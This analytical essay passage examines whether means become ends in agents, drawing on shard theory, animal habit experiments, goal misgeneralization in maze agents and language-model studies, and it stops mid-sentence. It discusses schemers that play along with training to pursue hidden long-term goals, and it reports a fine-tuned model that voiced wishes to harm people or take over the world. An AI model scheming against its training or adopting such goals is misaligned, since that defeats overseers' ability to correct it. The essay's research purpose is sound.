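If a means can become an end, then an agent that seeks reward as a means to something else can come to value reward for its own sake. A schemer, in Mallen and Shlegeris's sense, is such an agent, since it seeks reward in training so that it can act on some long-term project later.

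In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates what might happen to such an agent by imagining himself as an altruist. He accepts a deal under which a training algorithm will make him extremely good at stacking bricks, but he doubts he would come out as the same altruist with one new skill. The training would change his impulses and what he pays attention to. Because these are tied to both his skill at stacking bricks and how much he cares about them, the algorithm would have trouble improving one without changing the other.

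The analogy is an objection to the idea that a schemer's original goals "crystallize", staying exactly as they were while training improves only its abilities. Carlsmith leaves open whether enough of the altruism would survive to make the deal worthwhile. A schemer that expected its project to survive roughly intact might still have reason to play along.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the analogy to reward with the phrase "the instrumental becomes the terminal". As in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a schemer that never has occasion to stop pursuing reward may lose the goal it was pursuing reward to achieve. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, more reinforcement learning tends to overwhelm the influence of pretraining but not the tendency of an unused goal to disappear.

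As with the candy-shard, disuse alone doesn't necessarily weaken the old goal. And if the schemer thinks about its project every time it decides to seek reward, each success could also strengthen that thought. The brick-stacking argument is most convincing for an agent that no longer thinks about why it wants the reward.

This possibility challenges Turner's forecast that other motives would form first and keep reward from becoming the agent's main goal. Carlsmith's altruist starts with another motive, but that motive may not last through a long period of working for reward. The process by which a key becomes a value in shard theory could also make reward a value.

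An experimenter could test for the change by devaluing the project, either by convincing the agent that reward no longer helps the project or by getting the agent to stop caring about it. A schemer would then have no further reason to seek reward, while an agent that has come to value reward for its own sake would keep seeking it.

### A reward function that pays for the means

People who write or learn reward functions can also mistake a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, who dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

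One might hope that such a mistake is harmless, or even that it works like reward shaping and guides the agent along a sensible path. Marklund and colleagues show that it can instead produce the worst possible result, using an environment with three states:

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step, so it waits $1/\epsilon$ steps on average.
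- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of $-1$. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on.
- The *terminal goal* has a large reward $M$, after which the agent goes back to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy always moves on, and each round takes $1/\epsilon + 2$ steps on average and earns $M - 1$. If $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, that is a reward of 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

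Suppose the reward function is correct except that it pays $M/20$, here 5, at the instrumental goal. Moving on earns 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is $-1$, the lowest any policy can get. Raising $M$ does not help, because the bonus rises with it. With this bonus, the agent gets stuck whenever $\epsilon$ is below 1/19.

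Marklund and colleagues prove a general result about proxies that blend each state's true reward with its value estimate, which is the future reward the best policy can expect from that state, relative to that policy's average. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value estimate, since the terminal goal is one step away. For any fixed degree of blending, however slight, the proxy leads to an average reward of $-1$ once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, giving the value estimate a little over 2% of the weight is enough.

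A reward model could learn this mistake from people's judgments. In a common method, people compare short clips of behavior, and the algorithm treats the preferred clip as the one containing more reward. But people also consider where a clip ends. If two clips begin in the same state, someone may prefer the one that ends at the instrumental goal because good things can follow from there. The algorithm then records that preference as reward for being there. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value estimate plus a constant if every comparison is between single moves from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data.

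The same estimates would be harmless if used as potentials in potential-based shaping. The agent would gain reward for reaching the instrumental goal, lose it over the rest of the round, and get nothing extra for staying. The harm comes from rewarding the agent with the full estimate at every step.

The theorem about slight blending covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complex environments where the agent can't return often to the states with the highest rewards but can linger in states that merely lead to them. They concede that their exact definition of blending is probably too strict for real reward functions.

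Their result concerns misspecified reward functions, not motives that form inside an agent. The stuck agent is getting as much reward as it can under the function it was given, so its behavior isn't evidence that it has come to want the instrumental goal for its own sake. To test for that, an experimenter would have to train an agent on the correct rewards of 0, $-1$ and $M$ and see whether it still lingered at the instrumental goal.

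## Evidence from animals and people

Psychologists have run devaluation tests on rats since about 1980, and more recently on people. Most of their findings look like habit. The clearest case of a learned attraction involves a cue the animal never had to use.

### Rats that keep pressing

In the standard version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less appealing to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with an injection that causes nausea. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing it no longer produces food, so the rat cannot learn anything new from the results.

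Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), gave rats one food for pressing a lever and another for free. Rats that had become averse to the food they worked for pressed less than rats that had become averse to the free food. At this stage, the rats pressed only as a means of getting the food. Adams (1982) varied the amount of training and found that making the food aversive reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but made little difference after 500.

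Psychologists call the persistent pressing a habit. Lesion studies have separated a habit system from a goal-directed one in the rodent brain, so habit could explain Adams's result without the rat having come to like pressing, though that remains possible. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that rats with a choice of two responses during training stayed sensitive to devaluation however long they trained. If that holds generally, a routine may become independent of its purpose mainly when the animal has had no alternatives to compare.

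### Trying to make habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported a similar effect in 31 people, who pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts, made between 2011 and 2016, to produce habits by overtraining. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the left or right wrist. Some practiced twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock equipment. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74 percentage points on average, against 2 points for the other wrist, and extra practice made no significant difference.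 Another experiment used unpleasant noises instead of shocks and gave 72 people 4, 48 or 96 practice trials per signal. Those with 96 trials gave up the useless response as readily as those with 4.

In another experiment, 43 participants saw symbols that earned coins, some 160 times and others 32 times, before a "stock market crash" made certain coins count against them. Afterward, they held back equally well from both sets of symbols.

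The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi's procedure, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group averaged about 8,600 presses and the one-day group about 1,900. Both groups showed a similar preference for the snack they still wanted. The data favored, by about four to one, a model in which extra training did not affect this preference over one in which it did.

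Participants still sometimes pressed for the unwanted snack, and de Wit and colleagues accept that longer training might have produced habits. They cite a diary study by Lally and colleagues (2010) in which new everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254. People may also form habits quickly but override them when paying attention.

Some of the pressing that continues after devaluation may not be habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that people in the snack experiments were still working for food they wanted, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money, so that after devaluation one outcome meant a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training again produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most students adjusted to the change. The devaluation tended to have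 worked less well for students who kept responding for the devalued outcome, and some had misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same connection when they reanalyzed data from two earlier replications of Tricomi's experiment.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different kind of test, in which responding starts to *prevent* the reward. This test also failed to reveal habits.

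*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) is an exception. It describes a game-like phone app with which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. Yet the most engaged players, who had practiced more and earned more rewards, were *more* likely to stop once the reward lost its value. This is hard to explain if the amount of past reward alone determines how persistent a tendency becomes.

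These failures count against a crude version of shard theory, in which every step that reward strengthens often enough becomes independent of its purpose. They are less of a problem for a version in which learning depends on prediction errors. If people had mastered the keys on the first day, two more days of expected rewards would have added little. This explanation fits the rats less well, because a rat has presumably mastered a single lever well before its 500th press, yet extra training still changed the rats.

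Habits can be closely tied to a setting. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment by Neal and colleagues (2011) on people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema. A strong habit predicted that they would eat stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. This fits the claim that context triggers learned tendencies, but the tendency here was a habit, and these people presumably didn't value stale popcorn.

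### Rats that chase the cue

In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel and colleagues (2011) slid a lever into a rat's cage for eight seconds and then delivered a food pellet to a tray, regardless of what the rat did. Some rats, called goal-trackers, went to the tray when the lever appeared. Others, called sign-trackers, went to the lever, and sign-trackers often sniff and gnaw a lever as though it were food.

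The experiment used two lines of rats, one of which mostly tracked the sign and the other the goal. Both learned that the lever predicted food. In the sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine moved from the pellet to the lever during training, as expected if dopamine carries a reward prediction error. This shift did not occur in the goal-trackers. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors kept rats from learning to track the sign, but did not stop others from learning to track the goal.

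Robinson and Flagel (2009) had already shown that rats would poke their noses into a hole just to make the lever appear briefly, and that sign-trackers did this more than goal-trackers. A habit of approaching the lever can't explain this, because the nose-poke was a new action. The lever had become a valued cue rather than a valued subgoal, since the rats never had to do anything with it to get food. The rats may still have been drawn to the lever because it signaled food, so its appeal may not have been fully independent of the food.

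The result supports part of shard theory's mechanism, because something that merely accompanied reward became attractive in itself. It also shows that the same rewards can leave two animals attracted to different things. Predicting a rat's values from its schedule of rewards would therefore also require knowing which kind of rat it is.

Another lever experiment is harder for shard theory to explain. Robinson and Berridge (2013) paired a lever with a squirt of intensely salty water into the rat's mouth, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it. They had never tasted salt while they needed it, so no past reward could have strengthened the approach. A commenter on Pope and Turner's main essay brought up rats' sudden appetite for salt and new mothers' immediate care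 for their young. One reply conceded that hard-wired explanations predicted both better than shard theory did.

### Preferences that carry their old context

Experiments on human choice show another way the setting of past rewards can matter. In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) had people learn by trial and error which symbol in a small set gave the most points. The range of points was wide in some sets and narrow in others. Participants then chose between symbols from different sets.

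Their choices suggested that they had learned how good each symbol was relative to its own set. A simple rule for this, called range normalization, is

$$\text{learned worth} = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

where $r$ is the option's payoff and the other terms are the lowest and highest payoffs in the set. An option that pays 50 gets a score of 1 if the only alternative pays 14. If the alternatives pay 14 and 86, the same option gets 0.5. Bavard and Palminteri found that this rule fitted better than the main rival, which divides each payoff by the total on offer, though people rated middling options even lower than the simple rule implies. In earlier experiments of this kind, people often preferred the best option from a poor set to the worst option from a rich set, even when the latter paid more.

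In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) proposed that people reward themselves for reaching a goal, such as picking the best symbol on the screen, and that this internal reward adds to the points they earn. In their new experiment, two mid-value symbols earned the same points and came from sets with the same range, but one appeared more often next to a worse symbol, so choosing it was more often a success. People later preferred that symbol, which range normalization does not predict. Across seven studies, the model with internal rewards did as well as or better than range normalization.

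This comes closer to a valued subgoal than anything in the lever experiments. Picking the best available symbol is a step towards points, and people seem to get some reward from the step itself. But this doesn't mean they want the symbol for its own sake. They may simply overestimate how many points it earns.

This dependence on context also differs somewhat from the kind in shard theory, where a shard should be most active in situations like those in which it formed. Here the learning depends on the context, but the resulting preference persists when the symbol appears alongside different symbols.

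### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner's account of human values makes three assumptions:

1. The cortex learns from scratch. Genes lay out its large-scale plan, but the fine connections start out more or less random, and experience shapes most of the circuits.
2. The brain learns by prediction. It constantly guesses what it will sense or think next and corrects itself, which gradually builds a model of the world.
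3. The brain does reinforcement learning. Innate circuits deep in the brain produce reward, which makes the thoughts and actions that led to it more likely in similar contexts.

Proponents of shard theory infer from its first assumption that genes cannot directly wire up a fear of death. The idea of death forms during life, in neurons whose exact location genes cannot determine in advance. Genes can specify only simpler things, such as a reward for sugar when hungry, and people come to value juice, friends or justice through learning.

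There is good evidence, including the dopamine findings, that the brain learns by reinforcement, and few critics of shard theory dispute that it also learns by prediction. It is less clear how much each contributes to human values. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay that draws on shard theory, argues that these values are mainly linguistic concepts that people acquire through prediction, and that rewards help connect these concepts to behavior. This seems more plausible for a value like justice, which children hear about long before they have been rewarded much for acting justly, than for a taste for juice. Pope and Turner acknowledge that their account leaves out imitation and culture.

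### Why people help the stranger in front of them

Pope and Turner apply the theory to a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, in which someone walking past a drowning child can save it by sacrificing a pair of shoes. They assume most people would save the child, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

Pope and Turner guess that one crude innate circuit gives reward in response to smiles and another draws attention to things with large eyes. Someone who comforts a child or helps it find its parents then gets reward when the child smiles, and this strengthens concern for children's happiness and safety. Because nearly all of these rewards came face to face, the resulting shard is most active when a child is in view. Knowing that a child exists somewhere activates it less, and knowing that people are suffering somewhere activates it less still. Pope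 and Turner use the same idea to explain why people don't offer a thousand times as much to save a thousand children as to save one. People learned to help individuals, and a larger number of children does little to make the situation more like the ones in which they learned.

Pope and Turner's explanation is plausible, but there are others. Evolution may have favored concern for people nearby, who could help in return. The person at the pond can see that the help works, while a donor has to trust a charity. And nobody else is there to save the child, whereas millions of people could donate. All of these explanations predict more help for the child in the pond, so the fact that people do help that child more doesn't show which is right, especially as Pope and Turner fitted theirs to it afterwards.

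A better test would compare people who have spent years helping strangers by telephone, and hearing their relief, with people who have done as much helping in person. The telephone helpers should show a smaller gap between how much they care about near and distant strangers. Researchers would have to follow both groups from before they began, since people who already care about distant strangers may be more likely to volunteer for a helpline. Pope and Turner offer no evidence of this kind.

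### The objection from heritability

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory is close to a "blank slate" view of human nature and conflicts with behavior genetics. He cites an analysis of twin studies by Polderman and colleagues (2015), which covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. It found that heritability, the share of variation among people in a population that is due to genetic differences, averaged 0.49. Miller also lists evidence that food preferences, religiosity and moral attitudes are heritable, and puts the heritability of political values at about 40%.

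Miller also points out that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller would expect it to fall if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else. Genes also influence the structure of the whole cortex, which Miller thinks directly contradicts shard theory's first assumption.

Turner replied that a trait can be heritable without being hard-coded. Mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution presumably did not install a circuit for mathematics. Genes could affect how quickly a brain region learns or how its random connections are distributed. He also thought genes could influence the wiring of the cortex without specifying circuits for recognizing a dog or deciding how boldly to flirt. He added that the mechanism of shard theory could hold without the first assumption,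 though he would trust it less.

Heritable values are consistent with shard theory, because the theory says that values grow from rewards, and people can inherit different reward circuits. Steven Byrnes explained the rise in heritability with age in a similar way. A child may be born with rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing but grow up without hearing them. As an adult, the same person meets more ideas and has more freedom to choose among them, so people with similar innate rewards gradually come to live similar lives.

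Miller's observation that the shared family environment often has little effect is harder for shard theory to explain. If values depend on the history of reward, one might expect parents to have a clearer effect, since they control so many of a child's early rewards. Shard theorists can answer that two children in one home have different reward histories, and much of the variation in twin studies does come from factors that siblings don't share. But those factors also include illness, chance events in development and measurement error, so this is weak evidence that differences in reward cause the variation.

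### What is innate

In Byrnes's own model, as Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes it, the brain has a learning subsystem that adapts during life and a mostly hard-wired steering subsystem that trains it by supplying rewards and priorities. According to one summary of shard theory, Byrnes treats complex drives such as disgust and awe as innate, while shard theory allows only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to be innate.

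Byrnes called this contrast confused, because he more or less accepts the shorter list himself. Disgust, for example, is an innate reaction with mostly learned triggers. The thought of licking one's armpit can produce disgust without any gene having to encode the concept of an armpit. Innate circuits also receive tastes and smells directly, so some things can disgust a person who has learned nothing about them.

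Byrnes disagrees with Pope and Turner more about how simple the innate part is. They call the reward circuitry crude, while he thinks it is intricate and would take perhaps thousands of lines of code to describe, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. It also changes with age, as when puberty increases the sex drive. He considers it an open question what kind of innate reward could predispose someone to authoritarian politics. The same uncertainty affects the drowning child example. If the innate social rewards are more elaborate than a smile detector, they might favor people nearby from the start, and a history of face-to-face rewards would explain less of that preference.

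## Evidence from agents in mazes and grid worlds

Researchers choose every reward a small artificial agent receives in training, so experiments on such agents avoid the disputes about innate rewards that complicate the human evidence. Researchers can also freeze, copy and edit the trained agent's network. In the experiment most relevant to subgoals, an agent learned to collect useful items and then entered mazes where half of those items were useless.

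### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent picked up keys by touching them, and touching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up the key. It received a reward for each chest it opened but none for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent had stopped learning before the test, so it could not adjust.

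In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests.

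Training could not have discouraged the agent from taking keys it didn't need, because keys were scarce and it needed all of them. Under those conditions, an agent that takes every key behaves identically to one that takes only the keys it needs. Even if training had included some useless keys, the pressure to ignore them would have been weak. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 50-step detour would have reduced the value of later reward by only about 5%.

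The result resembles functional autonomy, because the agent kept pursuing a means after it stopped being useful. The agent had to find its way through new mazes, so it was not repeating a fixed series of movements. But its network had no memory and chose each move from a single image, so a simple tendency to approach anything that looks like a key could explain the detours. The inventory episodes support this explanation, because an agent that wanted to hold keys had no reason to chase keys it already held, unless it mistook the inventory pictures for more keys in the maze. The experiment can't show whether the agent had a value combined with a mistaken belief or a habit set off by the wrong cue.

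Langosco and colleagues also don't report how many useless keys the agent collected. They show that it earned much less reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but not how much of the loss came from collecting keys.

### How many useless keys it takes

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a grid-world version of the game. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. The rest had surplus keys, with 10 keys and 3 chests, and their share ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Under standard training, the agent put keys first until that share reached about 10%. In a similar game, a mouse had to go to a piece of cheese and not to the dish it usually lay on. There, the agent learned to go to the cheese once the two were apart in about 1% of training mazes.

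Rare exceptions may have no effect on an agent's behavior because they barely lower its average return. Suppose the best possible return in every maze is 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the mazes have surplus keys. An agent that always puts keys first can lose at most $\alpha$ on average, and it loses less if it still opens some chests. If it loses a fifth of its return in the surplus mazes, and these make up 10% of training, its average return is only 2% below the best possible. Training that stops within 2% of the best can therefore leave the agent's behavior unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that such an outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

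The researchers also tried training methods that favor mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. When they supplied the true best return for each maze, their most flexible method prevented the problem at every nonzero share they tested. When the method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past scores, it did worse on keys and chests than standard training, probably because the agent had rarely done well in mazes with few chests.

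So an agent won't necessarily end up collecting useless keys just because reward has often followed keys. If it meets enough mazes where the detour reduces its reward, it learns to tell useful keys from useless ones. But these agents met both kinds of maze from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how long an established attraction to keys would last if the useless keys appeared only later.

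*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case with shields. The agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. A shield earns no reward but protects the agent from one attack, which destroys both the monster and the shield. Agents trained on short episodes, which ended while monsters were still around, kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. In both the key and the shield experiments, credit from later rewards was enough to produce the useless collecting, even though collecting itself earned no reward.

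### The coin that the agent ran past

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

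This agent was rewarded only for touching the coin, but it mostly learned to go right and developed little attraction to coins. That fits Turner's claim that a reward function doesn't specify a goal, and it is a reason not to predict an agent's values from the object that triggers its reward. In another test, an agent that had always found its reward at a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although its training rewards hadn't favored color over shape.

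CoinRun also shows how a value estimate can differ from what an agent pursues. The agent's critic predicted the most reward when the agent was just to the left of the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to its prediction. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent that pursued whatever its critic rated highest would have stayed at the wall or returned to it, but this one ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. This looks more like a habit of moving right than a desire for any particular place.

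Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure this kind of difference. They compare how well two sets of explanations predict an agent's path $\tau$. In one set, the agent is heading for some particular square. In the other, it follows a fixed rule for responding to what is directly ahead. If the two sets are equally plausible to begin with, the probability that the path is goal-directed is

$$P(\text{goal-directed}\mid \tau)=\frac{p_{\text{goal}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{goal}}(\tau)+p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)}$$

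where each $p$ is the probability that one set of explanations gives to the path. On simulated paths in a 20-by-20 grid, a policy that went to the goal's old position scored above 99.9%. One that had memorized a route and wandered when it started somewhere else scored about 7%.

However, a high score rules out only crude habits. A rule like "step toward any key in the picture" isn't in the second set, because it depends on more than the square ahead. An agent following that rule could therefore score as goal-directed even if it had no interest in having keys. The researchers did not apply the measure to the agent that collected keys.

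### The cheese and the corner

Turner had predicted that an agent trained to find exits on the right-hand side of mazes would not learn a single goal that applied everywhere. If the exits were red, it might learn one tendency to go right and another to approach red things. It would do both competently, going right when it saw nothing red and heading for red squares when it saw them.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar case in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. Turner supervised the project. The mazes varied, but the mouse started at the bottom left, and in training the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. The network received an image of the whole maze at each step.

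The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere. They generated 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside its training region and the mouse had to choose between paths to the cheese and to the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In others it went toward the corner, and in some it reached neither.

A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would get the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese if the cheese was close to the top right corner, and if it was close, both in steps and in a straight line, to the point where the paths split. Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, the model's accuracy fell to 75.9%.

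This broadly fits Turner's prediction, because the mouse had at least two tendencies and its situation influenced which one it followed. But the prediction didn't cover how the mouse would choose between them. It also suggested that a visible target would attract the agent, but this mouse could always see the cheese and often ignored it. Langosco and colleagues had already reported that an agent trained this way would go to the corner, so only the combination of tendencies was new.

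The agent's training history helps explain the combination. Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen such networks, with the cheese confined to regions of different sizes. The two with the smallest regions, a single square and a two-by-two block, did not pursue cheese outside the top right area. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse can find it just by going there. With a five-by-five region, the last few steps depend on where the cheese is, so reward can strengthen a response to the cheese itself. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner suggest in a follow-up analysis that this response was later stronger in situations more like those in which it had earned reward, with the cheese nearby and close to the corner.

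Reaching the cheese ended the episode and earned the reward, so the cheese was not a subgoal. The top right region is a better candidate, because the mouse had to go there to reach the cheese during training and often still went there afterwards when the cheese was elsewhere. But the mouse tended to stop short of the corner itself. It may have valued being in that region, or it may just have learned to head up and to the right.

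### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network represents the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. They inspected these channels and found eleven that were active at the cheese's position.

To test whether the eleven channels affected the mouse's behavior, they replaced the numbers in all of them with numbers from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carried the position of the cheese, along with some other information that affected the choice.

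The researchers then set one of the 32,768 numbers, a single point in one channel, to a high positive value. The mouse often headed for the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to send the mouse to places far from its usual route to the corner, and editing all eleven channels worked only slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

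In a further experiment, they recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity as the mouse moved. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. They also compared the maze with a version in which the reachable top right point was higher up, and adding that difference drew the mouse toward the corner. Applying both edits at once produced both effects, which suggests that the two tendencies relied on at least partly separate mechanisms. But adding the cheese signal did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner signal did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

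These edits are better evidence about causes than behavior alone, but they don't show that the mouse valued cheese. Subtracting the cheese signal usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit probably changed whether the network detected cheese rather than how much the mouse wanted it. Moving the signal to another square may likewise have made the network detect cheese in the wrong place. A planner that wanted cheese would then head for that square, but so would an agent with only a habit of approaching cheese.

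### One goal or several

A mouse with fixed preferences could also choose differently in different mazes. Suppose cheese is always worth $C$ to it and the corner is always worth $K$, and it discounts each by the number of steps needed to get there, $d_C$ and $d_K$. It will go for the cheese when

$$\gamma^{d_C}\,C > \gamma^{d_K}\,K$$

Both motives are present in every maze, and only the distances change. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, this would not be a context-dependent motive.

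Grietzer and Turner argue against this simple account because it depends only on the number of steps. Once the extra steps around a wall are counted, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese shouldn't matter, yet it seemed to affect the mouse. But the evidence for this effect is weak. Leaving the distance out reduced the accuracy of the predictions only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and it made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

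Grietzer and Turner also suggest a single set of preferences that might explain the stronger effects. The mouse might gain something at every step from being near the corner, gain a fixed amount from being on the cheese, and not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Cheese near the corner would then be more attractive because the mouse would expect to gain from both. They doubt that these preferences would predict the mouse's behavior well, but they hadn't tested this. They favor the shard description, though they call their statistics suggestive and not fully rigorous.

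One commenter objected that the agent was too weak to support conclusions about more capable ones, and expected better training to produce a mouse that simply looked for cheese. Turner replied that the network already got the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a network with a quarter as many channels per layer. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region sometimes failed to go to it. But the results from the fifteen networks partly support the objection, because agents trained with larger regions found cheese elsewhere more reliably, though they still used its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. The mixture of tendencies in the five-by-five agent may therefore be typical of narrow training, and more varied training could make one tendency dominant.

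The commenter also proposed training DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on the same task, and offered an even bet that it would find the cheese more than 90% of the time. Turner said this result would be somewhat surprising.

### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in a grid world much like Door Key. They gave the model a text map of the whole grid and asked it to reach the goal one move at a time. The prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors. The model succeeded in all 100 runs in which it needed a key to open a door.

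The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of 100 runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. Wrong moves were rare, since about 97% of all its moves were optimal, and it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

It is hard to know how much of this was attraction to the key without a comparison. The model picks up a key automatically when it enters the key's square, so some pickups could have been accidents. A wrong move is defined as one that doesn't follow a shortest path to the goal, so if the key lay away from the goal, many wrong moves would approach it by chance.

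Arghal and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would be expected to do so in half. But it might have preferred that path even without the key. The researchers also ran the same grids without the key, but they report only how much the routes overlapped, not how often the model chose the path where the key had been. The model's success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce in 100 pairs of runs.

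Some of the mistakes could also come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid. In grids without keys, the researchers used the model's internal activations to reconstruct the positions it seemed to represent for the agent, the goal and the walls. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. The researchers did not report this analysis for the grids with keys.

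Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association when the key is useless. The model might also have taken the key as a precaution because the prompt described what keys are for. Both explanations seem more likely than a desire for keys, since the model left the key alone in most runs when taking it required a detour.

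The experiment provides little evidence about how the tendency formed. The researchers prompted the model and did not train it in the grid, so the results don't show whether reward ever strengthened an interest in keys. The model could have learned the association from text alone, whereas the agent that collected surplus keys could learn only from its rewards.

### Varying the reward for a step

None of these experiments compares agents that received different rewards for the same subgoal. The closest recent work on rewards for subgoals, *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025), measures how well agents learn tasks with essential subgoals that earn no reward. Even advanced algorithms designed to use subgoals struggled, and success depended heavily on how soon the reward followed the subgoal. The paper doesn't show whether an agent that does learn the subgoal will keep pursuing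 it when it becomes useless.

Marklund and colleagues vary the reward for an intermediate step, but only in a calculation. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this and then test whether the agent still pursues the step for its own sake. It is therefore unknown whether rewarding an agent for keys would make it more attached to them than rewarding it only for opening chests with them.

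## Evidence from language models

The agents in mazes and grid worlds had no concept of a grader, so experiments on them couldn't show whether an agent with that concept would come to care about the grader. Language models learn about graders from text before they receive any reward. Experiments on them from 2024 to 2026 suggest that reinforcement can make a model's behavior depend more on what it believes the grader rewards. They also suggest that the same reinforcement can teach a model different things, depending on the text it has already trained on and how the prompt describes the task.

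### Learning to play a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes another explanation for what a trained language model does, besides shard theory and reward-seeking, and credits it to many earlier writers. On this account, a model learns to simulate many kinds of characters during pretraining, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some idea of what each participant wants. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the model answers its users. Training on a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that response to that prompt.

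This would explain some odd results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Another model, which learned to use archaic names for birds, also said that the United States has 38 states. In both cases, the second behavior is what one might expect from the sort of person who does the first.

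Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the idea. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response in a training example, then

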